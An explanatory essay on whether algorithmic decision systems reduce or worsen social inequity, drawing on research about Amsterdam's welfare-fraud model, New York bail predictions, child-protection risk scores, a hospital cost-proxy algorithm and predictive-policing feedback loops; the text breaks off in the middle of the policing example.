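# Does AI Reduce Social Inequity or Worsen It? How the Framing Shapes Policy

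## What is the dispute, and which concepts does it rest on?

An algorithmic decision system consists of software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation to help an organisation decide how to treat a person, and the staff and rules around it. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and welfare offices to look for fraud. Supporters expect them to correct some of the prejudice and inconsistency in human decisions. Critics reply that the software learns from records of those same decisions, so it repeats past injustices faster and on more people.

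Courts and governments are still arguing about this. South Africa's High Court ruled that the automated vetting of applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant, a payment launched in May 2020, was unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case when the legal scholar Mark Gaffley wrote *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026). Such disputes depend largely on framing, which means describing a problem so that certain causes, culprits and remedies stand out. Amsterdam is an unusually well-documented example because the city disclosed its models and test results to journalists.

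### One welfare office, described three ways

In Amsterdam, a caseworker first screens every welfare application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to investigators. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and in some cases visit the home unannounced, and their work may delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a program meant to replace the caseworker's screening by giving each application a risk score. Reporters from three newsrooms told the story in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and many of the numbers come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

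Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot phase, saw Smart Check as a way to make the benefits system more efficient and less biased. The city had consulted outside experts, kept gender, nationality and age out of the model, and tested the results for bias. In internal tests, the program was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying files that deserved a closer look. The city had also tested the caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals than men and foreigners.

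Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, looked at the same precautions and called the project "fundamentally a bad idea". He objected to judging people by data on past behaviour when nobody can predict what they will do, and no bias test answers that objection. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefits recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop in March 2022. The council wrote that only around 3% of applications are fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate. Safeguards may do little to reduce such distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

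In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city described Smart Check as a tool that advises staff. It promised more equal treatment of groups, better use of investigators' time and fewer needless investigations, and it stressed that an employee would make every final decision. It also gave the need to keep welfare affordable as a reason for the tool.

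Each of them could cite results from the city's tests. The first model, in 2022, was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less, and most of that gap disappeared. In a 2023 live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, bias reappeared in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. The program also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the right ones. The city ended the pilot that November and went back to caseworkers.

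### Two questions that people run together

Arguments about Smart Check, and about most systems like it, tend to shift between two questions. The first is whether the system improved on what it replaced. The second is whether the remaining harm was unintended, or whether somebody wanted it or thought it worth keeping.

Judging whether a system improves things requires a baseline, meaning the process that would operate without it. For Smart Check the obvious baseline is the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, uses it when he describes the cancellation as a decision to return to a process with biases of its own. Other baselines can give other answers. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, and compared with that policy almost any targeted check intrudes on fewer people. An office could also pick files at random, or investigate less and spend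 the money elsewhere. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled discussing whether the city could have hired more people for personal contact with residents. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Two people who choose different baselines can agree on every statistic about Smart Check and still disagree about whether it would have helped.

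Purposeful harm includes harm that an agent intends and harm that an agent knowingly keeps in place because the agent benefits. The agent is often the deployer, the organisation that uses a system on people, as distinct from the developer that built it. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) suggests that employers buy automated hiring tools without evidence that the tools predict job performance because they do not care whether the tools work. The tools save money and serve as a legal defence. An employer can be indifferent in this way without disliking anybody, and whether the indifference amounts to purposeful harm depends on what the employer knows about the people the tool turns away.

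Any answer about improvement can go with any answer about intent:

| | Remaining harm is unintended | Remaining harm is purposeful |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than the baseline** | In tests, the reweighted Smart Check looked fairer than caseworkers, but it wrongly flagged parents more often, a gap the city had not looked for. | A hiring tool curbs interviewers' prejudice, but the employer keeps commuting distance as a factor, knowing that it tracks race, because it cuts staff turnover. |
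| **Worse than the baseline** | Smart Check's first model showed more bias against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers did, although its designers had tried to prevent this. | An employer who wants to exclude a racial group searches its data for innocent-looking traits that give the group away, and filters on those. |

The hiring examples are hypothetical, but they build on possibilities that Barocas and Selbst (2015) presented in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. A company called Evolv had found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of who would quit, but dropped the measure because residential segregation ties distance to race. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst expected masking, their term for hiding prejudice behind innocuous data, to be rare because they thought job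 discrimination was already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from it. They inferred this from employers' incentives and offered no count of cases.

A single system can also produce several harms that need different responses. Nobody in Amsterdam seems to have wanted a model that was harder on migrants, but suspicion of welfare applicants is partly policy. A city spokesperson told the reporters that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". Some philosophers would call this structural injustice, meaning that rules, norms, resources and routine actions together produce an unjust disadvantage that no one person's wrongdoing explains.

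### How a predictive system is made

The builders of a predictive system take past records, choose something to predict, and have a program find patterns that connect the two. The program then gives each new case a score, a threshold turns the score into a label, and a person or a machine acts on the label. Somebody makes a choice at every step. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) locates sources of harm throughout this sequence, from the state of the world before anyone collects data to the use of the finished product.

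Amsterdam trained its model on records of 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned largely from people whom staff had already found suspicious rather than from applicants in general. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned that if caseworkers had misjudged one ethnic group more often than others, the model could wrongly learn that this group commits more fraud. The city could have investigated a random sample of applications instead, but that would have cost money and put more innocent people through an investigation.

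The target is what a model is built to predict. No file records as fact that an applicant deserves investigation, so developers have the model predict a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Amsterdam used labels from its own staff and admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Other systems use arrests as a proxy for crime, or the painkillers a doctor prescribes as a proxy for a patient's pain.

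Suresh and Guttag use two imaginary engineers to show why the choice of target matters: collecting more data can fix a shortage of data, but not a bad target. One engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she collects more pictures of women and the results improve. Her colleague's program rates women as less suitable job candidates. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes, because his program predicts the ratings that people gave past candidates, and the problem lies in those ratings.

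Builders also decide which facts the program may use to calculate a score. Smart Check used 15, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Its designers tried to exclude gender, nationality and postal code, since a postal code can reveal ethnicity. Rotterdam, by contrast, used age, sex and marital status in its fraud model, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Leaving a trait out does not guarantee equal treatment, because the remaining facts may still correlate with it. Smart Check's first model did not use applicants' nationality but still treated nationalities unequally.

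Choosing the threshold is mostly a value judgment. Smart Check marked every application that scored above 0.56 for investigation. A higher threshold would have spared more innocent people but let more faulty applications through. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold in the pilot was too low, which would explain the excess investigations, but not why they fell on different groups than before. Narayanan complains that most studies comparing algorithms with human judges avoid this choice. He contrasts them with a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, which asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents thought even short detention was so bad that, judging by their answers, no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify jailing them before trial.

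Finally, the organisation decides how much to leave to people. Amsterdam planned for one employee to check whether a flagged file deserved investigation, another to investigate it and a third to decide. Such arrangements can greatly change a system's effects. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool lacked context or relied too much on historical data, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it. Both the harm from a biased score and the benefit from a good one would be smaller in that office than in one where software acts alone.

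It can be hard for outsiders to tell where a model's role in a decision ends and a person's begins. In October 2026 a British member of parliament asked how many benefit claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The Department for Work and Pensions replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply does not rule out that a model's output goes to an employee who then makes the referral, which would still be an algorithmic decision system.

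### Kinds of harm, and two terms from law

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) defines marginalised communities as those that face structural forms of social exclusion. Marginalisation is therefore more than bad luck in one decision. Women can face it even where they are a majority of the population.

Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms of algorithmic systems into five types. Allocative harm is the loss of goods or opportunities, such as a job, a loan, housing or a welfare payment. Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces a group's low standing by stereotyping, demeaning or omitting its members. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works worse for some people. For example, one study of speech recognition found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.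 The other two types are harm to relations between people, including violations of privacy, and harm to society at large.

Loss and demeaning treatment often occur together, but one can occur without the other. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2013 that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Suresh and Guttag use this case to distinguish the two harms. If the advertisements lead a lender to refuse a loan, the harm is allocative, but the stereotype is a harm even without such a loss. Losses are much easier to count than demeaning treatment. Amsterdam could compare how often different groups faced a wrongful investigation, but it had no comparable figure for what it is like to be a suspect because one has asked for help.

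US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) applies both terms to algorithms. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a hiring program marks applicants down for being women. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A program that marks applicants down for long commutes, and so rejects more Black applicants, could be an example if the employer has no good business reason for it. This distinction only partly matches the one between purposeful and unintended harm. A developer may use sex as an input without wishing to hurt anyone, and a deployer may keep a neutral-looking rule because it is profitable, even knowing whom it excludes.

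### How biased algorithms became a public issue

The worry is nearly as old as commercial computing. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science begins with Joseph Weizenbaum, who built an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s and argued that computerisation let large institutions solidify existing hierarchies. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias appears when a system is in use. Smart Check may have had all three. Any prejudice in the old investigations would be preexisting bias, and a training set with far too many suspicious cases is a plausible source of technical bias. The reversal during the pilot looks like emergent bias, although Lighthouse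 Reports could not determine its cause.

For twenty years this remained mostly an academic subject. Then, in 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program US courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. In 2018 Safiya Umoja Noble argued in a book that search engines reproduce racism and sexism, and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* described welfare technology as a distraction from a failed approach to poverty. The same year Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that three commercial face analysis products performed unequally by gender and skin tone, and news broke that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting program that penalised women. Narayanan recalls that the idea of a biased algorithm went from the fringe to near-consensus within a few years, partly because bias is easier to measure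 in one central program than in thousands of scattered human decisions. Scholars still disagreed about where the bias came from. Barocas and Selbst had told US regulators in 2015 that such discrimination almost always emerges from the process without a conscious choice by the programmers, while Ruha Benjamin argued in 2019 that bias against racial minorities is often built in, behind a language of progress and efficiency.

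## Where have AI systems reduced inequity?

People who hope to make institutions fairer with algorithms point to how badly the institutions decide without them. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict which defendants will misbehave before trial, Courthouse News reported. Orly Lobel, a law professor, argues in *The Equality Machine* (2022) that critics should compare an automated system with the flawed people it would assist or replace, not with perfection, and then work on improving it. That improvement is possible only if someone can find and correct the algorithm's bias.

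### Why an algorithm may be easier to inspect than a person

Suppose a company hires fewer women than men. The gap alone does not prove discrimination, because the applicants may have differed. A court has to find out what rule the recruiter applied and why. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes how hard that is. The recruiter may lie, and even an honest recruiter may not know, since people make many choices automatically and construct their reasons afterwards.

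Kleinberg and colleagues concede that the only way to know what an algorithm will do is to run it, so reading its code is not enough. But an investigator can run it as often as necessary, changing one fact about an applicant to see whether the score changes. Testers did something like this with Retorio, a product that assesses job candidates on video. According to Narayanan, the same video scored much higher after the testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. This experiment could not be repeated cleanly on a human interviewer, who would remember the candidate.

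The investigator can also look at how the developers built the program. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that there are two algorithms. The "trainer" searches past data for the rule that best predicts a chosen outcome, and the "screener" is that rule, which scores each applicant. If the screener favours men, the cause may be the outcome the developers chose, the past cases they supplied or the facts they let the program use. Investigators can check each of these separately. If none explains the gap, it may originate outside the decision, for instance in underfunded schools that leave some applicants with weaker records.

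Once developers know the cause, they can sometimes correct for it in ways that would be hard with people. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine teachers whose racial bias affects the recommendation letters they write for college applicants. Only a program with access to applicants' race can detect that students from one group earn better college grades than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions for them. This poses a problem for anti-discrimination law, which is often meant to keep race out of decisions altogether.

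All of this depends on records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for examination. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Amsterdam was unusually open about Smart Check. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors test whether the products work.

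Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects that this approach is too narrow because it only examines whether similar people are treated alike in a single decision. A college could judge all applicants accurately by the same grades and test scores and still pass on the racial inequality of the schools they came from. Kleinberg and his co-authors would agree, but they consider it progress to have established that the gap comes from the schools and not the admissions office. Green argues that an admissions process that leaves the gap in place is still not fair, however easy it is to inspect.

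### Bail in New York: large gains in a simulation

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated what would happen if a program ranked defendants by risk and judges jailed the riskiest. Missed court dates would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailing would have fallen by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed court dates. The main analysis counts missed court dates as "crime" because New York law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court.

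Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues explained the method in a 2017 working paper of the same title. They started with records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained the program to predict missed court dates from facts the judges also had, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record. The program did not use race as an input. They then tested it on cases that were not used in training.

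The hard part was that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done at home. A judge might see a gang tattoo that no record mentions and jail every young man who has one. The young men whom the judge released would then be safer than those in jail, even if their records looked identical, and a program that learned only from the released would underestimate the risk of the others. The researchers dealt with this in several ways:

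- **Comparing lenient and strict judges.** Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released and let the program choose whom to jail in addition. Since all of these people had in fact gone home, their behaviour was known. The stricter judges had jailed an extra 13 people per 100 and cut crime by 18.7%. The program could have achieved the same cut by jailing an extra 6.3.
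- **Filling in the missing outcomes.** To simulate releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers assumed that they would behave like released defendants with similar records. The headline figures rest on this assumption.
- **Assuming the worst.** They then supposed that every defendant whom the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. The program still cut crime by 14.4%, or jailing by 18.5%.

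The judges released almost half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed a court date. The researchers also trained a second program to predict whom the judges would jail. Following its predictions worked better than following the judges' actual decisions, which suggests that whatever else swayed judges in the courtroom, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's own mood, mostly made their decisions worse.

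Algorithms also tend to outperform volunteers in experiments. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated a well-known experiment in which laypeople had predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. They got the same result with the original data, but the algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants, like judges in most cases, did not learn straight away whether each prediction was right.

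Better prediction did not automatically produce more racial equality. The working paper compares several rules for choosing whom to jail, all with the same total number of people in jail:

| Rule | Fall in missed court dates | Black share of those jailed | Hispanic share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | – | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Program, no racial constraint | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
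| Program, same racial shares as under the judges | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Program, same racial shares as among all defendants | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |

On its own, the program would have slightly raised the Black share of people in jail. The large improvement appears only in the last row, where the researchers required it, and the requirement added few missed court dates. A government would have to impose the same requirement, since a company selling a risk tool has no particular reason to do so on the government's behalf. Jailing fewer people overall would also reduce inequity, because Black and Hispanic defendants made up 89% of those New York's judges jailed and would gain the most.

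All these figures are based on the assumption that judges follow the program's recommendations exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues made this assumption to estimate the potential gain, and wrote that only pilots could show the actual effects. One reason for caution was that New York judges had already been receiving recommendations from a simpler, six-question risk tool and seemed to give them only modest weight.

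### What happens when judges receive the scores

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges statewide to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a money payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Given the same scores, judges in whiter counties increased leniency more than judges in counties with more Black residents, so white defendants benefited more. A racial gap can widen this way even if every judge treats the Black and white defendants in their own courtroom alike. Testing the score itself would not reveal this, because the gap comes from where defendants live and which judge they face.

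In later work, the economist Albright (2024) separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it by comparing bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because if a released defendant commits a violent crime, they can point out that the official tool advised release. Adherence again varied among judges. Recommendations can therefore reduce jailing considerably, but only for defendants whose judges choose to rely on them.

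Judges may also respond differently to the same score depending on who the defendant is. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* summarises an experiment in which judges received descriptions of imaginary defendants, some with a risk estimate and some without. With the estimate, the probability of a jail sentence fell from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and rose from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. Judges might behave differently with real defendants, but the experiment shows that information meant to discipline judgment can widen a gap between richer and poorer defendants or, as it did here, reverse one.

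Some overrides are surely justified. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether people who reject an algorithm's advice contribute knowledge that the algorithm lacks or bring back the bias it was meant to remove. The evidence on this question is unusually good in child protection, because two places with similar tools kept detailed records of what their staff did.

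### Child protection in Allegheny County

American child protection agencies receive reports about millions of children each year and cannot visit every family, so staff decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator. A missed case can end in a child's injury or death, while an unnecessary investigation is intrusive and can lead to a family losing a child. Black children are far more likely than white children to be the subject of an investigation.

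Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool combines records from child protection, courts, jails and other county services to predict whether a court will remove a child from home within two years. Staff normally see a score from 1 to 20. If the score exceeds 17 and there is a child aged 16 or under, the system recommends an investigation by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate. Race is not an input.

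*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from before and after the tool's introduction. Before then, staff investigated reports involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, and the gap in how often children were taken from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Most of the change occurred among high-risk cases, where the default applied.

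In a before-and-after comparison, the effect of another reform can look like the effect of the tool. The researchers could partly rule this out for removals from home. Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every report of outright abuse, so the tool could not influence those cases, and the researchers used them as a comparison group. They could not do this for the decision to investigate. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the tool.

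Independent researchers had found a smaller improvement. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, used county data from 2015 to 2018 and added a hypothetical third case, in which the score alone decided:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
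| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

On these numbers, the tool barely changed the gap, and staff prevented a much larger one. Stapleton and colleagues counted children and compared rates without adjustment, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports over a longer period and, in some analyses, adjusted for the kind of allegation and who made it. The measured gap depends on these choices and on the data used. An earlier analysis by Stapleton's team, based on data that the county later corrected, had put the gap at 11.3 points before the tool and 9 points after.

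Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the county never meant the score to decide alone, so the last row of the table describes a system that does not exist. That is a fair point about Allegheny County, where the tool should be compared with staff working without it. The simulation is still useful to any agency considering removing staff to save money. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found no sign that the county's staff were more willing to follow the tool's advice for one race than for another. Staff were also less likely to follow the wrong scores that a technical fault produced for a time.

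NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that campaigns against unnecessary investigations of families, raised a different objection to the county's results. An official evaluation had attributed the smaller gap partly to an increase in the number of white children with open cases. The group did not see putting more white parents under supervision as a victory for Black parents. A gap between two groups can shrink because one is better off or because the other is worse off, and its size alone does not show which happened.

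Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to answer this by counting mistakes. They counted an investigation as needless if the child was not then removed from home, and a decision not to investigate as a miss if the child was later removed. Both errors became rarer for Black and for white children. This is better evidence of a benefit than the narrower gap, but the agency helps decide which children are removed, so the measure partly reflects its own judgment. A better test would use records kept by someone other than the agency to see what happened to the children.

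### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, ran that test in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers discussed each new report as usual. For a random half of households, they could also see a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the researchers tracked them through statewide hospital records.

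Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. This is a small average change, but it was concentrated among the children in most danger, and the share of children with extremely high values fell by 60%. The county carried out no more investigations than before. The change in the index is only just statistically significant, and none of its six components is significant in the full sample.

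Without the score, girls, Hispanic children, Black children and children from low-income families suffered more of this harm than others. These gaps were an estimated 50% to 80% smaller with the score, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true change could be zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how their statistical software handled the data. Based on the revised analysis, they are fairly confident that the tool did not widen the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income.

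The clearest change for Black children was in who was investigated. Teams without scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similarly low risk, while teams with scores investigated both groups at about the same rate. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 members. Allegheny County, where about half of all reports involve a Black child, has much more data on this question but no random assignment.

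Teams with scores made better choices about which children to investigate. When they sent an investigator, the chance of finding an injured child rose from 6% to 11%, and the children they decided not to visit were safer than those left unvisited in the control group. Surprisingly, they did this without investigating high-scoring children more often. The score summarized a long family history that staff could already look up but had little time to take in. It contained nothing about the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with scores talked more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Almost all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

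This helps explain why staff using the score did better than Grimon and Mills estimate the score would have done alone. A child may have a high score because of old problems that an investigator has already examined, so another visit would achieve little. A child with a low score may have just described abuse to a teacher. The software corrected the staff's bias against low-risk Black children. According to the same estimates, leaving decisions to the score would have put Hispanic and low-income children under more surveillance, biases that the staff corrected.

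### Lending and generative AI

The evidence that algorithms make lending fairer is more mixed than its reputation suggests. Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and two co-authors studied American mortgages for which a government-backed body carries the risk of default, so differences in interest rates should not reflect a borrower's risk to the lender. Their 2019 working paper reported that Black and Latino borrowers paid more than comparable white borrowers, and that the disparity was about 40% smaller at lenders that used algorithms. In the version published in 2022, that advantage disappeared for one large category of mortgages and remained only for some of those insured by the Federal Housing Administration. A lender that removes loan officers' prejudice from its pricing can still charge more to customers who are less likely to shop around.

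With generative AI, which produces text and other content on request, people use the system themselves instead of being scored by it. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. It reports that workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled gained most, and the best workers gained little. By contrast, in an experiment with small-business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser helped owners whose businesses were already doing well but left those with weaker businesses worse off.

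The Kenyan owners had to use more judgment than the support workers. The support workers received suggestions for a narrow task from a system that had learned from their most successful colleagues, while the owners had to decide which questions to ask and which advice to act on. Both studies looked at models much weaker than today's, and neither compared users by race or class, so they are limited evidence about social inequity. Still, they give a reason to doubt that access alone will help disadvantaged people most.

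### What the successes have in common

In the cases with the best evidence of a benefit, the existing process led to mistakes that software could help reduce. Staff in Allegheny County and Colorado had more family history than they could use, and they rarely found out how their decisions had turned out. In Allegheny, screeners did not find out what happened to the families they had screened out, so they learned little from experience.

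Staff also contributed their own judgment. In Colorado, managers trained teams with examples in which the score was misleading, such as a child with no history but a new allegation for which the law clearly required a visit. Teams had to agree unanimously, and the tool improved equity more in larger teams. How closely people followed the score mattered less than whether they had a good reason to depart from it. The gains in Allegheny came mainly from cases with a strong default, while the Colorado teams had no default.

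Finally, somebody had made equity a goal and measured whether the tool improved on earlier practice. The New York program reduced the Black share of people in jail only under an explicit constraint, and the Colorado researchers could detect harm to children because they had arranged access to hospital records. These conditions may be hard to reproduce. Eiermann notes in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that most studies of such tools cover a single jurisdiction, usually in criminal justice, and that it is largely uncertain whether their results hold elsewhere. Agencies willing to let researchers test their tools may also be better run than most. An agency that copies the software without the training, staff time or measurement has little reason to expect the same results.

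## How do AI systems make existing harms worse?

The tools in Allegheny County and Colorado helped partly because staff could overrule a score and someone measured the results. Many organisations use software without either safeguard, and some systems would do damage even with both. Much of the damage that researchers describe has one of four causes: developers choose the wrong thing to predict, a system's own decisions distort its data, many organisations rely on the same screening tool, or no one is left who can make an exception.

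### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

American hospitals run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, drawing on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

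The software gave every patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and Black patients made up 17.7% of this group. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

The problem was the software's target, the cost of a patient's care in the following year, which the developer chose to represent health need. The software did not use race as an input. The choice of target seemed reasonable because insurers record costs precisely, sick people usually cost more than healthy ones, and the program was partly meant to save money. The predictions were also accurate for both races, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, Black patients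 went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but a poor patient may still lack transport, childcare or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that distrust and doctors' own prejudice reduce the care Black patients receive. If one of two equally ill patients seldom manages to see a specialist, the software correctly predicts that this patient will cost less. The hospital then offers the extra nurse to the other patient, and the one who has already had too little care misses out again.

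To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained two new programs on the same hospital data, one to predict costs and the other to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the first and 26.7% under the second. Predicting illness instead of costs nearly doubled their share, a large effect, though smaller than the better-known 46.5% figure suggests.

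Doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients with lower scores, so they could have corrected the error, but they corrected very little of it. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black, while 18.3% would have been if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost. This cut their measure of bias by 84%. A bad proxy may be one of the easier faults to repair, but somebody has to find it first. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to find this one because they had the software's inputs and predictions as well as the patients' medical records, and outside researchers rarely get all of these.

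### When a system produces its own evidence

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen next. Police then send extra patrols to those places. Officers find more crime where they spend more time, so the patrols add to the records used for the next forecast.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this problem in Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two mostly poor, non-white areas than elsewhere, while estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was about equally common across the city. Lum and Isaac fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software. If police had followed its forecasts, they would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs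 at similar rates.

A simple example shows why the software does not detect its error. Two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Police used to patrol North more heavily, so their files contain 60 crimes from North and 40 from South.

Police could divide patrols in proportion to recorded crime, a rule that *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed mathematically. Suppose the files contain 60 crimes for North and 40 for South, the police have 100 patrols in each round, and one patrol in five finds a crime in either area. North gets 60 patrols, which find 12 crimes, and South gets 40, which find 8. The files now contain 72 crimes for North and 48 for South, so North still has 60% of the total and gets 60 patrols again.

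Lum and Isaac simulated a different rule. The software picks the places with the most predicted crime, and the police record 20% more crime wherever it sends them. Suppose ordinary policing records 60 crimes in North and 40 in South in every round. The software always picks North, where the police now record 72.

| Crimes on file, North and South | Patrols in proportion to records | Extra patrols to the "hotspot" |
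|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 (North 60%) | 60 and 40 (North 60%) |
| After round 1 | 72 and 48 (60%) | 132 and 80 (62%) |
| After round 2 | 84 and 56 (60%) | 204 and 120 (63%) |
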